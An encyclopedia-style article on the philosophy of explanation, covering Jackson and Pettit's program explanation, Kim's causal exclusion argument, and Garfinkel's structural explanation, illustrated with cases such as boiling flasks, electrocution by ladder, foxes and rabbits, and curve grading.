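# Program Explanation: How Structural and Individual Causes Can Both Explain, and What This Means for Group Attitudes

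## Why do lower-level causes seem to leave higher-level causes with nothing to do?

Program explanation is an account of how a large-scale or abstract fact can explain an event that smaller-scale causes produce. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed it in papers from 1988 onwards, partly to make sense of how beliefs and desires explain behaviour. They also wanted to settle whether historians, economists and sociologists do better to explain events by features of a society, such as its unemployment rate or class structure, or by facts about its individual members. Jackson and Pettit answered that both sorts of explanation can be good because they give different information, a position they named explanatory ecumenism. The same question arises over groups that act as units. People explain what a company's employees do by what the company decided, but it is unclear whether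 the decision explains anything that the employees' own reasons do not.

Suppose unemployment rises in a city and thefts rise over the following year. One researcher explains the thefts by the rise in unemployment. Another interviews the thieves and explains each theft by the thief's motive. One man owed rent, for example, and one woman wanted to hurt the owner of the cannery where she had lost her job. If the interviews cover every theft, the unemployment rate seems to have nothing left to explain.

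The example simplifies the facts about crime. Cantor and Land (1985), in *Unemployment and Crime Rates in the Post-World War II United States*, used annual American figures for 1946 to 1982 to test two hypotheses, that unemployment lowers crime and that it raises crime. People without work spend more time at home, where they deter burglars, but some of them also gain a reason to steal. The philosophical puzzle is what the unemployment rate could contribute, assuming it is linked to the crime rate, once we have a full account of the individuals involved.

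### Levels and realizers

A city's unemployment rate is a higher-level property, which the city has because some of its members have jobs and others don't. The realizer of a higher-level property is the particular lower-level state that makes it present on a given occasion. If 10% of a city's 100,000 workers are unemployed, the realizer of that rate is the joblessness of those particular 10,000 people. The joblessness of any other 10,000 would have realized the same rate. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and it is the main reason for thinking that the rate is a different property from the joblessness of any particular set of people. The rate still depends completely on individuals. It cannot change unless somebody gains or loses a job, although people can gain and lose jobs without changing it, as when one person starts work on the day another stops. This dependence is called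 supervenience, which means that nothing can change at the higher level without some change at the lower level.

Minds seem to be related to brains in the same way. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, which encodes intentions to reach for a particular target, such as a piece of fruit. Andersen's computer program correlated patterns in the recordings with the monkeys' reaching, and it could then predict with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Average firing rates, in spikes per second, encode the intentions. Very different sequences of individual spikes can yield the same average, so a single intention can have many realizers at the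 level of single neurons.

The puzzle also depends on a distinction between causal efficacy and causal relevance. A property is causally efficacious when the effect occurs in virtue of it, so that it helps produce the effect. A property is causally relevant when it belongs in a causal explanation of the effect, whether or not it is efficacious. Every cause has countless properties that are neither. If a loud, green, ten-year-old alarm wakes a sleeper, only its loudness explains the waking. Some authors use these terms differently. In *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007), an essay on Pettit's theory, efficacy is a relation between events that holds however one describes them, and relevance concerns which properties of the cause explain the effect. Jackson and Pettit apply both terms to properties, and their argument depends on whether a property can be relevant without being efficacious.

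### What individualists claim

Explanatory individualists hold that facts about individuals always explain social events better than facts about society do. Jackson and Pettit's chief target is the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. According to *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992), Elster wants detail for instrumental reasons, but he also thinks that an explanation improves simply by coming nearer to the mechanism that produced the event: "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Jackson and Pettit quote the political theorist Michael Taylor making the same point.

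In a later text that the newsletter writer Michael Heller reproduces, Elster calls methodological individualism an injunction rather than a doctrine. Social scientists are to look for microfoundations, the individual-level workings beneath a social pattern. Elster regards methodological individualism as a form of reductionism, which he credits with driving progress in science. He admits that the search will often fail in practice, because too many agents contribute to a decision or the information about them is poor. Many scholars then treat a firm, a political party or a whole nation as a single agent. Elster objects that this assumption is often so unrealistic that the explanation fails from the start.

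A social scientist could agree that detail is valuable and still think that the unemployment rate explains something. To conclude that the rate is redundant, we also need a premise about causation, roughly that only the lower-level causes produce events and that nothing explains an event without helping to produce it.

### Four assumptions and a test

Jackson and Pettit set that premise out in their 1990 paper *Program Explanation: A General Perspective*, as part of a set of four assumptions that most people would accept one at a time:

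1. A causal explanation of an event has to direct us to a property that is causally relevant to the event.
2. Causal efficacy is one way for a property to be causally relevant.
3. A property is not efficacious if it stands in a certain three-part relation to some other property.
4. Causal efficacy is the only way for a property to be causally relevant.

The third assumption carries most of the weight. It lays down that a property F is not efficacious in producing an effect if there is a distinct property G for which all of the following hold:

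- F is efficacious in producing the effect only if G is.
- F does not help to produce G, so it is not an earlier link in a chain that runs through G to the effect.
- F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as a spark combines with a gas leak to produce an explosion.

The clauses about chains and combinations keep the test from excluding ordinary causes. The fall of one domino is efficacious in toppling the last only if the falls of the dominoes between them are, but it is still a cause because it helps to topple them. A spark may need a gas leak to cause an explosion, but it makes its own contribution. The test excludes a property that depends on another for its efficacy but neither helps to produce that other property nor combines with it to produce the effect.

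When someone pushes a square peg against a round hole whose diameter equals the side of the square, the peg does not go in, and its squareness is a good explanation. At the moment of contact, though, the peg stops because parts of its corners meet parts of the rim and neither gives way. The squareness stops the peg only if this rigid overlap does. The squareness is also not an earlier cause of the overlap, as the push is, because a peg of that shape, lined up with that hole, already overlaps it. And the squareness adds no resistance beyond that of the wood. All three conditions hold, so by the test the squareness is not efficacious.

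The peg is a slightly odd example, since the overlap at the corners is not what makes it square. *Beyond Program Explanation* sets it aside, along with Pettit's example of boiling water that cracks its container, because in neither case is the lower-level cause a realizer of the higher-level property. But the test is not stated in terms of realizers and still applies to the peg, so it covers more than the relation between a property and what realizes it.

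The unemployment rate is realized by the joblessness of particular people, not by their motives for theft, which come later in the causal chain. The rate should therefore be compared with their joblessness. It contributes to the thefts only if somebody's joblessness does. It did not put any of them out of work, and it is not an extra hardship on top of their lost wages. (News of the rate might frighten people, but the news is a separate cause.) So the rate fails in the same way the squareness did.

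The same test applies at each lower level. The rigidity of the wood resists the peg only if the forces between its molecules do, and the same reasoning applies to those forces and whatever underlies them. The test stops only at properties with nothing beneath them, so only the properties of basic physics count as efficacious. The fourth assumption says that only efficacious properties are relevant, and the first requires every causal explanation to cite a relevant property, so no causal explanation outside basic physics is any good.

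An individualist who used this reasoning to rule out the unemployment rate as a cause would have to rule out the thieves' motives too, because a motive is related to the firing of neurons much as the rate is related to people without jobs. The four assumptions give no reason to stop at the level of persons, so Elster would need another one, such as social scientists' special interest in what people want and believe. But that reason would be about researchers' interests rather than the level at which causes operate.

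Jackson and Pettit think it absurd to conclude that engineers, doctors and historians never explain anything causally, so they keep the test but give up the assumption that only efficacious properties are relevant. They propose that a higher-level property can be relevant by programming for an effect, which means ensuring that some efficacious lower-level property is present without causing it to be present.

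### Could efficacy rise from below?

A less drastic reply is that the squareness could inherit some efficacy from the overlap, which produces the effect. Jackson and Pettit reject this reply for two reasons.

One reason is that the lower-level property screens off the higher-level one. A fragile glass is dropped and breaks. To be fragile is to have some internal structure or other that makes a thing break under light blows. Once we specify the glass's actual molecular structure, adding that it was fragile contributes nothing to the explanation of how it broke.

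The argument is weaker than it looks because the molecular structure guarantees the fragility, so we cannot remove the fragility while holding the structure fixed to see whether the glass still breaks. The fragility may add nothing only because the structure already includes it. Higher-level causes can also screen off lower-level ones. Once we know that one of Andersen's monkeys intends to reach for a particular piece of fruit, knowing the exact sequence of neural spikes may not change how strongly we expect it to do so. This is close to the view that causes are difference-makers.

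Their other reason is that too many properties would inherit efficacy. Fragility is the property of having some property that leads to breaking. We can define meta-fragility as the property of having some property that makes a thing fragile, so every fragile glass is meta-fragile. If fragility inherits efficacy from the molecular structure, meta-fragility should inherit it from fragility, and we can define further properties of this kind without end. It is hard to believe that they all help to produce the breaking when a glass is dropped. A defender of inherited efficacy could restrict the inheritance to properties that appear in the laws of some science, which would include fragility and exclude meta-fragility, but would then have to explain why appearing in a law gives a property the power to produce anything.

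### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, an American philosopher of mind, reached a similar difficulty by another route. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause became dominant after attempts to reduce types of mental state to types of physical state had failed. Kim attacked that view, non-reductive physicalism, in books of 1998 and 2005 and in a number of articles. His argument, in the form that List and Menzies sketch and with the monkey's intention as the example, runs as follows:

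1. The intention to reach is distinct from every neural property, because many patterns of firing can realize it.
2. The intention supervenes on neural properties.
3. Suppose that the intention causes the reach, which is a physical event.
4. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause (the causal closure of the physical). So some physical property is causally sufficient for the reach, and the obvious candidate is the firing pattern that realizes the intention on this occasion.
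5. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect (the exclusion principle).
6. Therefore the intention does not cause the reach, which contradicts the supposition.

Under this argument, the non-reductive physicalist must either identify the intention with something physical or deny that it causes anything. Applying the argument to the unemployment rate would require replacing closure with the claim that every social effect has a sufficient cause in facts about individuals. That claim is much easier to doubt, since droughts and epidemics also bring down governments.

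The many replies to Kim reject different steps of his argument. Reductionists deny that the intention is distinct from anything physical. Kim himself took this view of beliefs and intentions, which he thought could be reduced in terms of their causal roles. Nancy Cartwright and Scott Sturgeon have questioned closure, though most people in the debate accept it.

Others attack the exclusion principle. One might say that the reach has two sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets each strike the heart. Such cases exist, but *Beyond Program Explanation* calls it "exceedingly implausible" that every action is one. Kim also objected that if the intention were a second sufficient cause, it would have produced the reach even without the physical cause, and closure would then fail. *Beyond Program Explanation* instead treats mental and physical properties as distinct but their instances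 as identical. On this view, the monkey's intending is the same event as the firing of its neurons, so there are never two competing causes.

Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, distinguishes two versions of the exclusion principle. On Kim's version, a sufficient lower-level property rules out the higher-level one as a cause. On the other version, a property and another that supervenes on it never both cause the same effect, but either could be the one excluded. List and Menzies deny that either version is true in general. They count a property as a cause if it makes a difference to the effect, meaning that across relevantly similar situations the effect occurs when the property is present and does not occur when it is absent. They argue that whether exclusion holds depends on the facts of the case. When it does hold, the higher-level cause sometimes excludes the lower-level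 one.

Jackson and Pettit's answer concedes more than most. They accept that the intention does not produce the reach and that the unemployment rate does not produce the thefts, but they deny that either therefore no longer helps explain the outcome. Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* later recommends this as a simpler reply to Kim than the appeal to difference-making. Critics respond that a property that produces nothing is causally idle, whatever else it ensures.

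## What is a program explanation?

A program explanation explains an event by citing a property whose presence ensured, or made very likely, that something at a lower level would produce the event. The property did not produce the event itself. Jackson and Pettit first used the idea in *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988) to solve a problem about the mind, and they gave it a general form in 1990.

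Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from injury and leads people to wince and pull away. In human beings, the states that play these roles are presumably brain states. But the contents of some beliefs also depend on the believer's surroundings. Hilary Putnam illustrated this with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is not H2O. Suppose a thirsty woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth each reach for a glass. The woman believes the glass contains water, while her double has a belief about the other liquid. Their brains are in the same state, and that state moves their arms. It is hard to see how the content of the woman's belief could explain her reaching if that content depends partly on the chemistry of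 distant rivers.

Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, reports that Jackson and Pettit classed beliefs that depend partly on a person's surroundings as causally relevant but not efficacious. Many combinations of brain state and surroundings can amount to believing that a glass contains water. Each includes a brain state that, in a thirsty person, sends the arm towards the glass. The belief ensures that some such brain state is there, and the brain state moves the arm.

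The name comes from computing. When a computer puts a list of names in alphabetical order, currents in its circuits carry out every step, but we can still explain the sorted list well by saying that the computer was running a sorting program. The program ensures that some suitable pattern of currents will flow, whatever names we enter and whatever chip the machine contains.

Critics of Pettit argue in *Beyond Program Explanation* that the comparison with a computer program can mislead. A program seems to secure the right currents by causing them, whereas Jackson and Pettit need a relation that is not causal. Programming properties resemble the computer's running of the program rather than the copy stored on the disk. The stored copy is an earlier cause of the currents. The running consists in currents flowing in a certain pattern, so it is related to them much as the unemployment rate is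 related to the joblessness of particular people.

### Pettit's conditions

Pettit set out three conditions in *The Common Mind* (1993), his book on psychology and society. A higher-level property programs for an effect of a certain type if:

1. The presence of the higher-level property involves, in a non-causal way, the presence of some lower-level properties or other.
2. All or most of the lower-level properties that could play this part are such as generally to produce an effect of that type in the circumstances.
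3. The lower-level properties that are actually present do produce the effect.

One of Pettit's examples is an eraser that bends because it is elastic. An elastic thing must have some molecular structure that makes it elastic, but it need not have any particular one. Most such structures would let the eraser bend under a thumb, and its actual structure did. The elasticity therefore programs for the bending.

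Each condition rules out some cases. If someone lights a burner under a flask of water, the burner ensures that the water molecules will move fast, but it does so by heating them. It is therefore an ordinary earlier cause and fails the requirement of non-causal involvement. Or suppose the water is boiling and about to crack the flask when someone smashes it with a hammer. The temperature would have ensured a crack, but the molecules didn't produce this one, so the temperature fails the third condition. The second condition does the most to distinguish programming from mere dependence on a lower level.

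In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Pettit gave a simpler definition, which leaves out the words "most" and "generally". A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer at any lower level gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. The property therefore guarantees the effect, whatever realizes the property. The definition also treats the effect as having realizers of its own, so a property can program for a reach of the arm without programming for any exact path the arm takes.

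### The cracking flask

Jackson and Pettit's best-known example is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A molecule strikes the glass and breaks a molecular bond, which starts the crack. A process explanation would cite that molecule's position and momentum, which produce the effect, while a program explanation would cite the water's temperature.

Imaginary numbers make the difference easier to see. Say that 1,000 bonds hold the wall together and that the flask cracks if any one of them breaks. At boiling point, each bond has a 1% chance in any given minute of receiving a blow hard enough to break it, and the chances are independent of one another. The chance that every bond survives the minute is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance that the flask cracks is

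1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

At some lower temperature, each bond has only a 0.001% chance of receiving such a blow, so the chance that the flask cracks within the minute is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1%.

Now suppose that the water boils and the 412th bond is the first to break. However closely we traced the path of the molecule that broke it, we still wouldn't know whether the flask would have survived if that molecule had gone elsewhere. We can work that out from the temperature. The other 999 bonds would still have faced the same blows, and the chance that at least one would have broken is again about 99.996%, so the flask would almost certainly have cracked anyway.

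The cooler flask would also crack about one time in a hundred. The process explanation could then be the same as for the hotter flask, down to the speed of the molecule and the position of the bond. But without that blow the cooler flask would almost certainly have lasted the minute, so temperature programs only for the hotter flask's crack.

The temperature also doesn't explain why the crack began where it did. At that temperature, the flask is nearly certain to crack, but any particular bond has only about one chance in a thousand of breaking first. So the temperature programs for the crack, but not for its starting at the 412th bond. To explain that, we need to cite the molecule that broke the bond.

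*Beyond Program Explanation* sets this example aside because the guilty molecule does not realize the temperature, but a small change to the description removes the difficulty. Temperature depends on the average energy of motion of all the molecules, so the whole history of their motion during a minute realizes the water's being at boiling point throughout that minute. Many different histories could have realized this. Nearly all of them include a blow that breaks a bond, and the guilty molecule's blow is part of the history that occurred.

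An intermediate temperature is harder to classify. If each bond had a 0.1% chance of breaking, the flask would crack within the minute about 63% of the time. Pettit says a programming property must ensure the lower-level causes or at least make them probable, but he doesn't say how probable, so programming seems to be a matter of degree.

A piece of uranium is an example without this vagueness. It emits radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. Having some decaying atoms is a property of the whole piece, but the particular atoms that are decaying emit all the radiation. Any other decaying atoms would also have emitted radiation, so the property programs for the emission with certainty. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing explains why these atoms decayed rather than others. But the emission is still unsurprising, because a gram of the most common kind of uranium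 contains about 2.5 × 10^21 atoms, and roughly 12,000 of them decay every second.

### Modal information

The temperature gives us what Jackson and Pettit call modal information, which is information about what would have happened in other possible circumstances. A process explanation describes the actual history, while a program explanation shows that the history could have gone in many other ways and still ended in the same kind of event. Each leaves out information that the other provides. Someone who knows only that the water was boiling doesn't know which molecule broke the bond, and someone who knows only about the molecule doesn't know that the flask was bound to crack. Jackson and Pettit's case for explaining social events by unemployment or class structure depends on this difference.

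A physicist might object that the process explanation already contains the modal information, given the laws of physics, but recovering that information requires temperature, the higher-level property that the process explanation left out. From the laws, we can work out what would have happened if the guilty molecule had moved a little to the left, or if the molecules had been arranged in any other way, but each calculation covers only one arrangement. To conclude that the flask was bound to crack, the physicist would have to collect the arrangements the water might have been in, which have its temperature in common, and find that nearly all of them end in a crack. Demeter makes a similar point about the peg that will not go into the round hole, where the geometrical explanation contains information missing from an account of the particles.

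According to *Beyond Program Explanation*, Pettit presents programming as a relation between higher-level and lower-level causes in the world, not as an account of how people find out about them, so it does not depend on what anyone knows. Some other molecule would have cracked the boiling flask if the one that did had not, whether or not anybody had a thermometer.

### Two properties with one realizer

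A man dies from an electric shock when his aluminium ladder touches a power line. The ladder conducts electricity because aluminium contains electrons that are free to move through it. These electrons also make the ladder opaque by stopping light from passing through. So the same electrons realize both the ladder's conductivity and its opacity, and they carry the fatal current. But the man dies because the ladder conducts electricity, not because it is opaque.

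The ladder's conductivity programs for the man's death, but its opacity does not. This difference would be hard to explain if higher-level properties simply inherited the efficacy of their realizers. Jackson and Pettit can explain it by considering other ways each property could be realized. An opaque ladder could be made of dry wood or painted fibreglass, and the man would probably have survived on either. A conductive ladder could be made of steel, copper, or wood soaked in salt water, and any of these could have killed him.

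The result depends on which realizers we count. Aluminium also conducts heat well, and nearly every ladder that conducts heat well is metal and so conducts electricity too. If we count only the ladders that the man might really have been standing on, the ladder's ability to conduct heat programs for his death. That seems wrong, since conducting heat is at most a sign of the property that mattered. Diamond conducts heat better than any metal but does not conduct electricity, so a diamond ladder would have been safe. We get the right answer if we count every possible realizer, including far-fetched ones like this, as Pettit's 2017 definition requires.

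But that definition is too strict for the flask. About four in every 100,000 histories of the boiling water contain no breaking blow, so not every possible realizer of the temperature would have cracked the glass. Under the 1993 conditions, the temperature still programs for the cracking because they require only that most realizers would have caused it, but then we need some way of deciding what counts as most. Physics supplies one for molecules, but for ladders, and even more for unemployment rates, we have to judge which alternatives are relevant. This does not make programming unreal, but two people who agree on all the facts about a case might disagree about whether a property programs for the effect because they have different alternatives in mind.

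### Programming and supervenient causation

In 1984, Jaegwon Kim proposed that mental states are supervenient causes of what people do. As Demeter states the definition, one thing's having a property F is a supervenient cause of another thing's having a property F* when the following hold:

- F supervenes on a lower-level property G of the first thing.
- F* supervenes on a lower-level property G* of the second thing.
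- There is an objective causal connection between G and G*.

Kim regarded this as a kind of epiphenomenal causation, since all the real causation occurs between G and G*. In his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*, he wrote that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from his earlier proposal. According to Demeter, Jackson agreed and treated program explanation as a special version of supervenient causation.

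A concert example shows why supervenient causation and programming differ. During a quiet passage, an audience member named Fred coughs, and the conductor is annoyed. The audience has the property of containing someone who is coughing because Fred is coughing, and Fred's cough causes the brain state that realizes the conductor's annoyance. So the fact that someone coughed is a supervenient cause of the annoyance. It also programs for the annoyance if the conductor would have been just as annoyed by anybody else's cough.

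Now suppose the conductor has learned to ignore all coughs except Fred's. Fred is a critic who savaged his last concert, and the conductor recognizes his cough. All of Kim's conditions still hold. Fred's cough still makes it true that someone is coughing, and it still causes the brain state that realizes the annoyance. But if any of the other 2,000 people in the hall had coughed instead, the conductor would not have minded. So the fact that someone coughed no longer programs for his annoyance or explains it well. To understand why he is annoyed, we need to know that Fred was the one who coughed.

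The ladder's opacity is a supervenient cause of the man's death in the same way. Supervenient causation requires only that the actual realizer produce the effect, while programming also requires that other realizers would have produced it. This difference gives a reply to Kim, and Pettit's 2017 definition makes the extra requirement explicit. This requirement is compatible with Jackson's view, since a special version of supervenient causation can have extra conditions.

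Kim could accept all this and still say that the difference is not substantial. On either model, the higher-level property produces nothing, and Kim thought that such a property could only give us information about the causes at work below. Jackson and Pettit agree that it produces nothing, but they think that citing it can still be a causal explanation. Kim held that an explanation is causal only if the events it cites are really cause and effect, and he thought that any looser standard would weaken the idea of causal explanation.

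Kim also held a principle of explanatory exclusion, that an event cannot have two causal explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. Demeter thinks program explanation is inconsistent with this principle, but the principle allows two explanations if one depends on the other. A program explanation does depend on a process explanation, because a property programs for an effect only if something at a lower level actually produces it. Program explanation conflicts instead with a conclusion Kim drew from the principle, that a dependent explanation teaches us nothing once we have the complete one. The boiling flask is a counterexample to this conclusion if a complete explanation is a full account of how the crack came about. Kim could avoid the counterexample by including in the complete explanation everything that would have happened under other arrangements of the molecules,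 but that would include the modal information too.

Demeter has a different argument for keeping the models apart. Kim assumed that the properties of a whole depend only on the properties of its parts, so two people with the same internal make-up must have the same psychology. Jackson and Pettit devised their model for beliefs whose contents also depend on the believer's surroundings. So the two models fit different pictures of the mind. But this can't be the whole difference between them, because in some cases, like the coughing audience, the higher-level property depends only on the parts.

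Demeter also proposes that a property is causally relevant if it raises the chance of the effect. The temperature of the boiling water qualifies, since it raises the chance of a crack from about 1% at the lower temperature to about 99.996%. But the ladder's opacity may also qualify. A transparent ladder would have to be made of something like glass or acrylic, which don't conduct electricity, so a man on an opaque ladder is more likely to be electrocuted. Raising the chance of an effect is therefore not enough for programming, which depends on how the property's various realizers would behave.

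### When a program explanation adds little

A property can program for an effect and still explain very little. When a fragile glass breaks on a stone floor, its fragility meets all of Pettit's conditions, because any structure that makes a glass fragile would have made it break. But this is true by definition, since "fragile" means easily broken. Someone who knows the structure of the glass and how the floor broke it learns nothing from hearing that it was fragile, whereas someone who knows all about the molecule that cracked the flask still learns something from hearing that the water was boiling. The fragility is informative only to someone who knows neither the structure nor the force of the blow, and who might otherwise think that somebody had thrown the glass. The eraser's elasticity, which Pettit used to illustrate his model, is a similar case.

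Meta-fragility and the endless series of similar properties also program for the breaking, though only philosophers would cite them to explain it. These properties cannot plausibly all help to produce the breaking, but they can all ensure it.

Beliefs and desires give more informative explanations than fragility does, even if functionalism is right. On that view, part of what it means to want a drink is to be in a state that tends to make one reach for drinks, so it isn't surprising that any realizer of the desire would do this. But the causal role of a desire is much wider than that of fragility. If the woman wants a drink and believes that there is water in the glass, we can expect her to reach around an obstacle, to ask someone to pass the glass if she can't get to it, and to lose interest if she learns that it contains vinegar. We could not infer all this from the definition of wanting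 a drink, because much of it depends on what else she believes.

Another difficulty arises when the effect would have occurred anyway. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. He won't become pregnant whatever the brand or dose, so taking contraceptive pills guarantees the effect however that property is realized. But taking the pills doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant.

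Pettit's 1993 conditions handle the case of the man who takes birth control pills, because they require the lower-level properties to produce the effect, and the hormones in the pills do not contribute to his not being pregnant. The 2017 definition handles it only if "gives rise to" means more than "is enough to guarantee". Requiring instead that the effect would not have occurred without the programming property would wrongly exclude cases with a backup cause. Suppose someone had been standing by with a hammer, ready to crack the flask if the boiling water did not. The flask would have cracked either way, but the temperature would still have programmed for the crack that the water produced. A theory that treats higher-level causes as difference-makers has to handle the hammer case in some other way.

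### Process and program as relative terms

A program explanation needs a lower-level property that is efficacious. But by Jackson and Pettit's test, only the properties of basic physics are efficacious. Demeter calls this the absolute sense of the distinction between programming and efficacious properties. In this sense, the momentum of the molecule that causes the crack may only program for the crack, if there are more basic properties. Since nobody can identify those properties in practice, Jackson and Pettit conclude that nearly all the explanations we give are program explanations.

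They also allow a relative sense, in which a property counts as efficacious relative to one at a higher level. A thief's motives are efficacious relative to the unemployment rate but programming relative to the activity of the thief's neurons, which is itself programming relative to the neurons' chemistry. A process explanation in this sense is an explanation at the lower of the two levels we are comparing.

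The choice between the absolute and relative senses of efficacy matters if there is no lowest level, so that every physical property depends on others without end. If efficacy is absolute, no property would then be efficacious, and none would program for an effect, because Pettit's conditions require lower-level properties to produce that effect. Demeter argues that Kim's model has this problem, since every causal relation would supervene on another and none would be genuine, but that the program model avoids it. The program model avoids it only if efficacy is relative. Pettit's 2017 definition uses the relative sense, since it concerns what the realizers at any given level would give rise to and does not require a lowest level.

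The relative sense of "efficacious" weakens Jackson and Pettit's initial claim that the unemployment rate does not help to produce thefts. If "efficacious" only means "at the lower of two levels", the claim amounts to saying that there is a level below the unemployment rate, which nobody disputes. To make a stronger claim about the rate that does not also apply to the thieves' motives, they would need to show that individual causes produce their effects in a way that social causes do not.

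## Why did Garfinkel think social structure explains what individual facts cannot?

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel defended structural explanation in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), several years before Jackson and Pettit published their model. A structural explanation explains a social outcome by a feature of the society or group rather than by the particular people involved. Garfinkel started from the questions that explanations answer, not from the properties that produce effects. He thought that individual and structural explanations usually answer different questions, and that individual explanations take for granted facts that only the structure explains.

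### Contrast classes

Garfinkel illustrates the idea with a story about Willie Sutton, who robbed American banks in the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. The story is probably untrue (Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post, calls it apocryphal), but Garfinkel's point doesn't depend on its being true.

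When someone asks why something happened, the alternatives they have in mind are the question's contrast class. The priest's contrast class contains honest ways of life, and Sutton's contains other places to rob. A good answer has to explain why this happened rather than one of the alternatives. Greed might explain why Sutton stole, but not why he chose banks, since greedy people rob grocery shops too.

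Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, had proposed a similar analysis in 1980. As Evolving Thoughts explains it, a why-question consists of a fact, the alternatives to that fact, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of answer is on the topic. An account of the nerve signals in Sutton's arm would not answer the priest, even if it were true, because he was asking about Sutton's reasons. (Jackson and Pettit also use the word "contrastive", but in a different sense.)

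### The foxes and the rabbit

Garfinkel's best-known example comes from ecology. A fox eats a rabbit in a wood that has many foxes. We could explain the death by the size of the fox population, or by the rabbit's having come too close to a particular fox at a certain time. Garfinkel thought that the meeting explains why this fox, rather than another, ate the rabbit at that place and time, but that the size of the population explains why the rabbit died rather than survived.

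Suppose that the wood has 50 foxes and that each has an independent 2% chance of catching the rabbit in a given month. The rabbit escapes any one fox with a chance of 98%, so its chance of being caught by at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that the 17th fox catches the rabbit. Without that fox, the rabbit would still have faced the other 49, and its risk would have been 1 − 0.98^49, or about 63%. Removing the fox that killed the rabbit would therefore hardly have changed the rabbit's risk, whereas removing 40 foxes, leaving only 10 in the wood, would have cut it to about 18%.

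Garfinkel calls this redundant causality. Any of several possible causes would bring about the effect, and if one had not occurred, another would have. In such cases, an explanation that cites only the actual cause is too specific. If the rabbit had come to the stream ten minutes later, it would not have met the 17th fox, and an explanation citing that meeting would no longer apply. But the rabbit would still have been in a wood full of foxes. Garfinkel wanted explanations that would still hold after small changes like this.

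Redundancy also comes in degrees. The chance that another fox would have caught the rabbit is 63%, so in 37% of such cases the rabbit would have survived the month without the 17th fox. With 200 foxes, the risk would be about 98% with or without any one of them, and Garfinkel's point would be much stronger. With 10 foxes, his point would be much weaker, because a rabbit that one fox caught would have had only a 17% chance of being caught by one of the other nine.

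The size of the fox population may not be the right thing to cite, either. Suppose instead that each of the 50 foxes keeps to its own territory, and that the rabbit never leaves one of these territories, where the fox has a 64% chance of catching it. The rabbit's risk is the same as before. But removing that one fox would save it, at least until another moved in, while removing the other 49 would make no difference. The number of foxes in the wood would still help to explain how many rabbits die each year, but not why this rabbit died. So to judge Garfinkel's explanation, we need to know how the foxes share the wood as well as how many there are.

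In the wood without territories, Garfinkel's account and the program model give the same result for the fox population. A large population makes it likely that some fox will catch the rabbit, so it programs for the death, although a 64% chance is well short of ensuring it. Garfinkel gets this result by asking which alternatives the question is about, while Jackson and Pettit get it by asking what a property ensures.

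### Only one A to get

Garfinkel's other main example is about a teacher who decides, before the final exam, how many of each grade to award. Of 50 students, one will get an A, 24 will get Bs and 25 will get Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. She gets it because her paper is the best in the class. Its originality and thoughtfulness alone don't explain the grade, because if ten students had written original and thoughtful papers, nine of them would still have missed the A.

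The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, uses the example to show how a structure limits a contrast class. If the teacher could give any student any of the three grades, there would be 3^50 possible sets of results, or about 7.2 × 10^23. Under the curve, the teacher has 50 ways to award the A and about 6.3 × 10^13 ways to choose 24 of the other 49 students for the Bs, which makes about 3.2 × 10^15 possible sets, or one in 230 million of the original number. The curve also makes the grades depend on one another, so if Mary gets the A, her classmate Bob can't. Without the curve, we could infer nothing about his grade from hers.

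Garfinkel calls a limit of this kind a structural condition. Haslanger stresses that the limit is a feature of the world, not just of the conversation. Someone who has never heard of the curve may ask why Mary got an A and be satisfied to hear that she wrote a thoughtful paper. But that would still be a poor answer, because a thoughtful paper was not enough for an A in that class.

To explain why there was only one A, we have to cite the teacher's decision to grade on a curve, not the exam papers. If every student had studied twice as hard, there would still have been one A, and if Mary had been ill, somebody else would have got it. According to Garfinkel, explaining Mary's A by her paper presupposes the teacher's decision. The paper explains why Mary was the student who got the A, given that exactly one student would. Haslanger doubts that someone who asks why Mary got an A presupposes all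 of this in the sense linguists now give the word, but she notes that Garfinkel need not have had that technical sense in mind.

The same distinction applies to unemployment. Suppose a city has 100,000 workers and 90,000 jobs, with one worker to a job. Qualifications, contacts and luck may explain why one woman is out of work and her neighbour is not, but they don't explain why 10,000 people are. As long as there are 90,000 jobs, a course that helps the woman find work will leave somebody else without a job.

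Garfinkel made a similar point about incomes. In *Inequality* (1972), the American sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues found that family background and schooling explained surprisingly little about which individuals earned more than others. Garfinkel thought that who ends up rich or poor might be largely a matter of chance, but that the overall pattern of inequality could still be stable and explainable. The rules of a lottery, for example, explain why there is one winner and a million losers, even though nothing interesting explains why one ticket won and not another.

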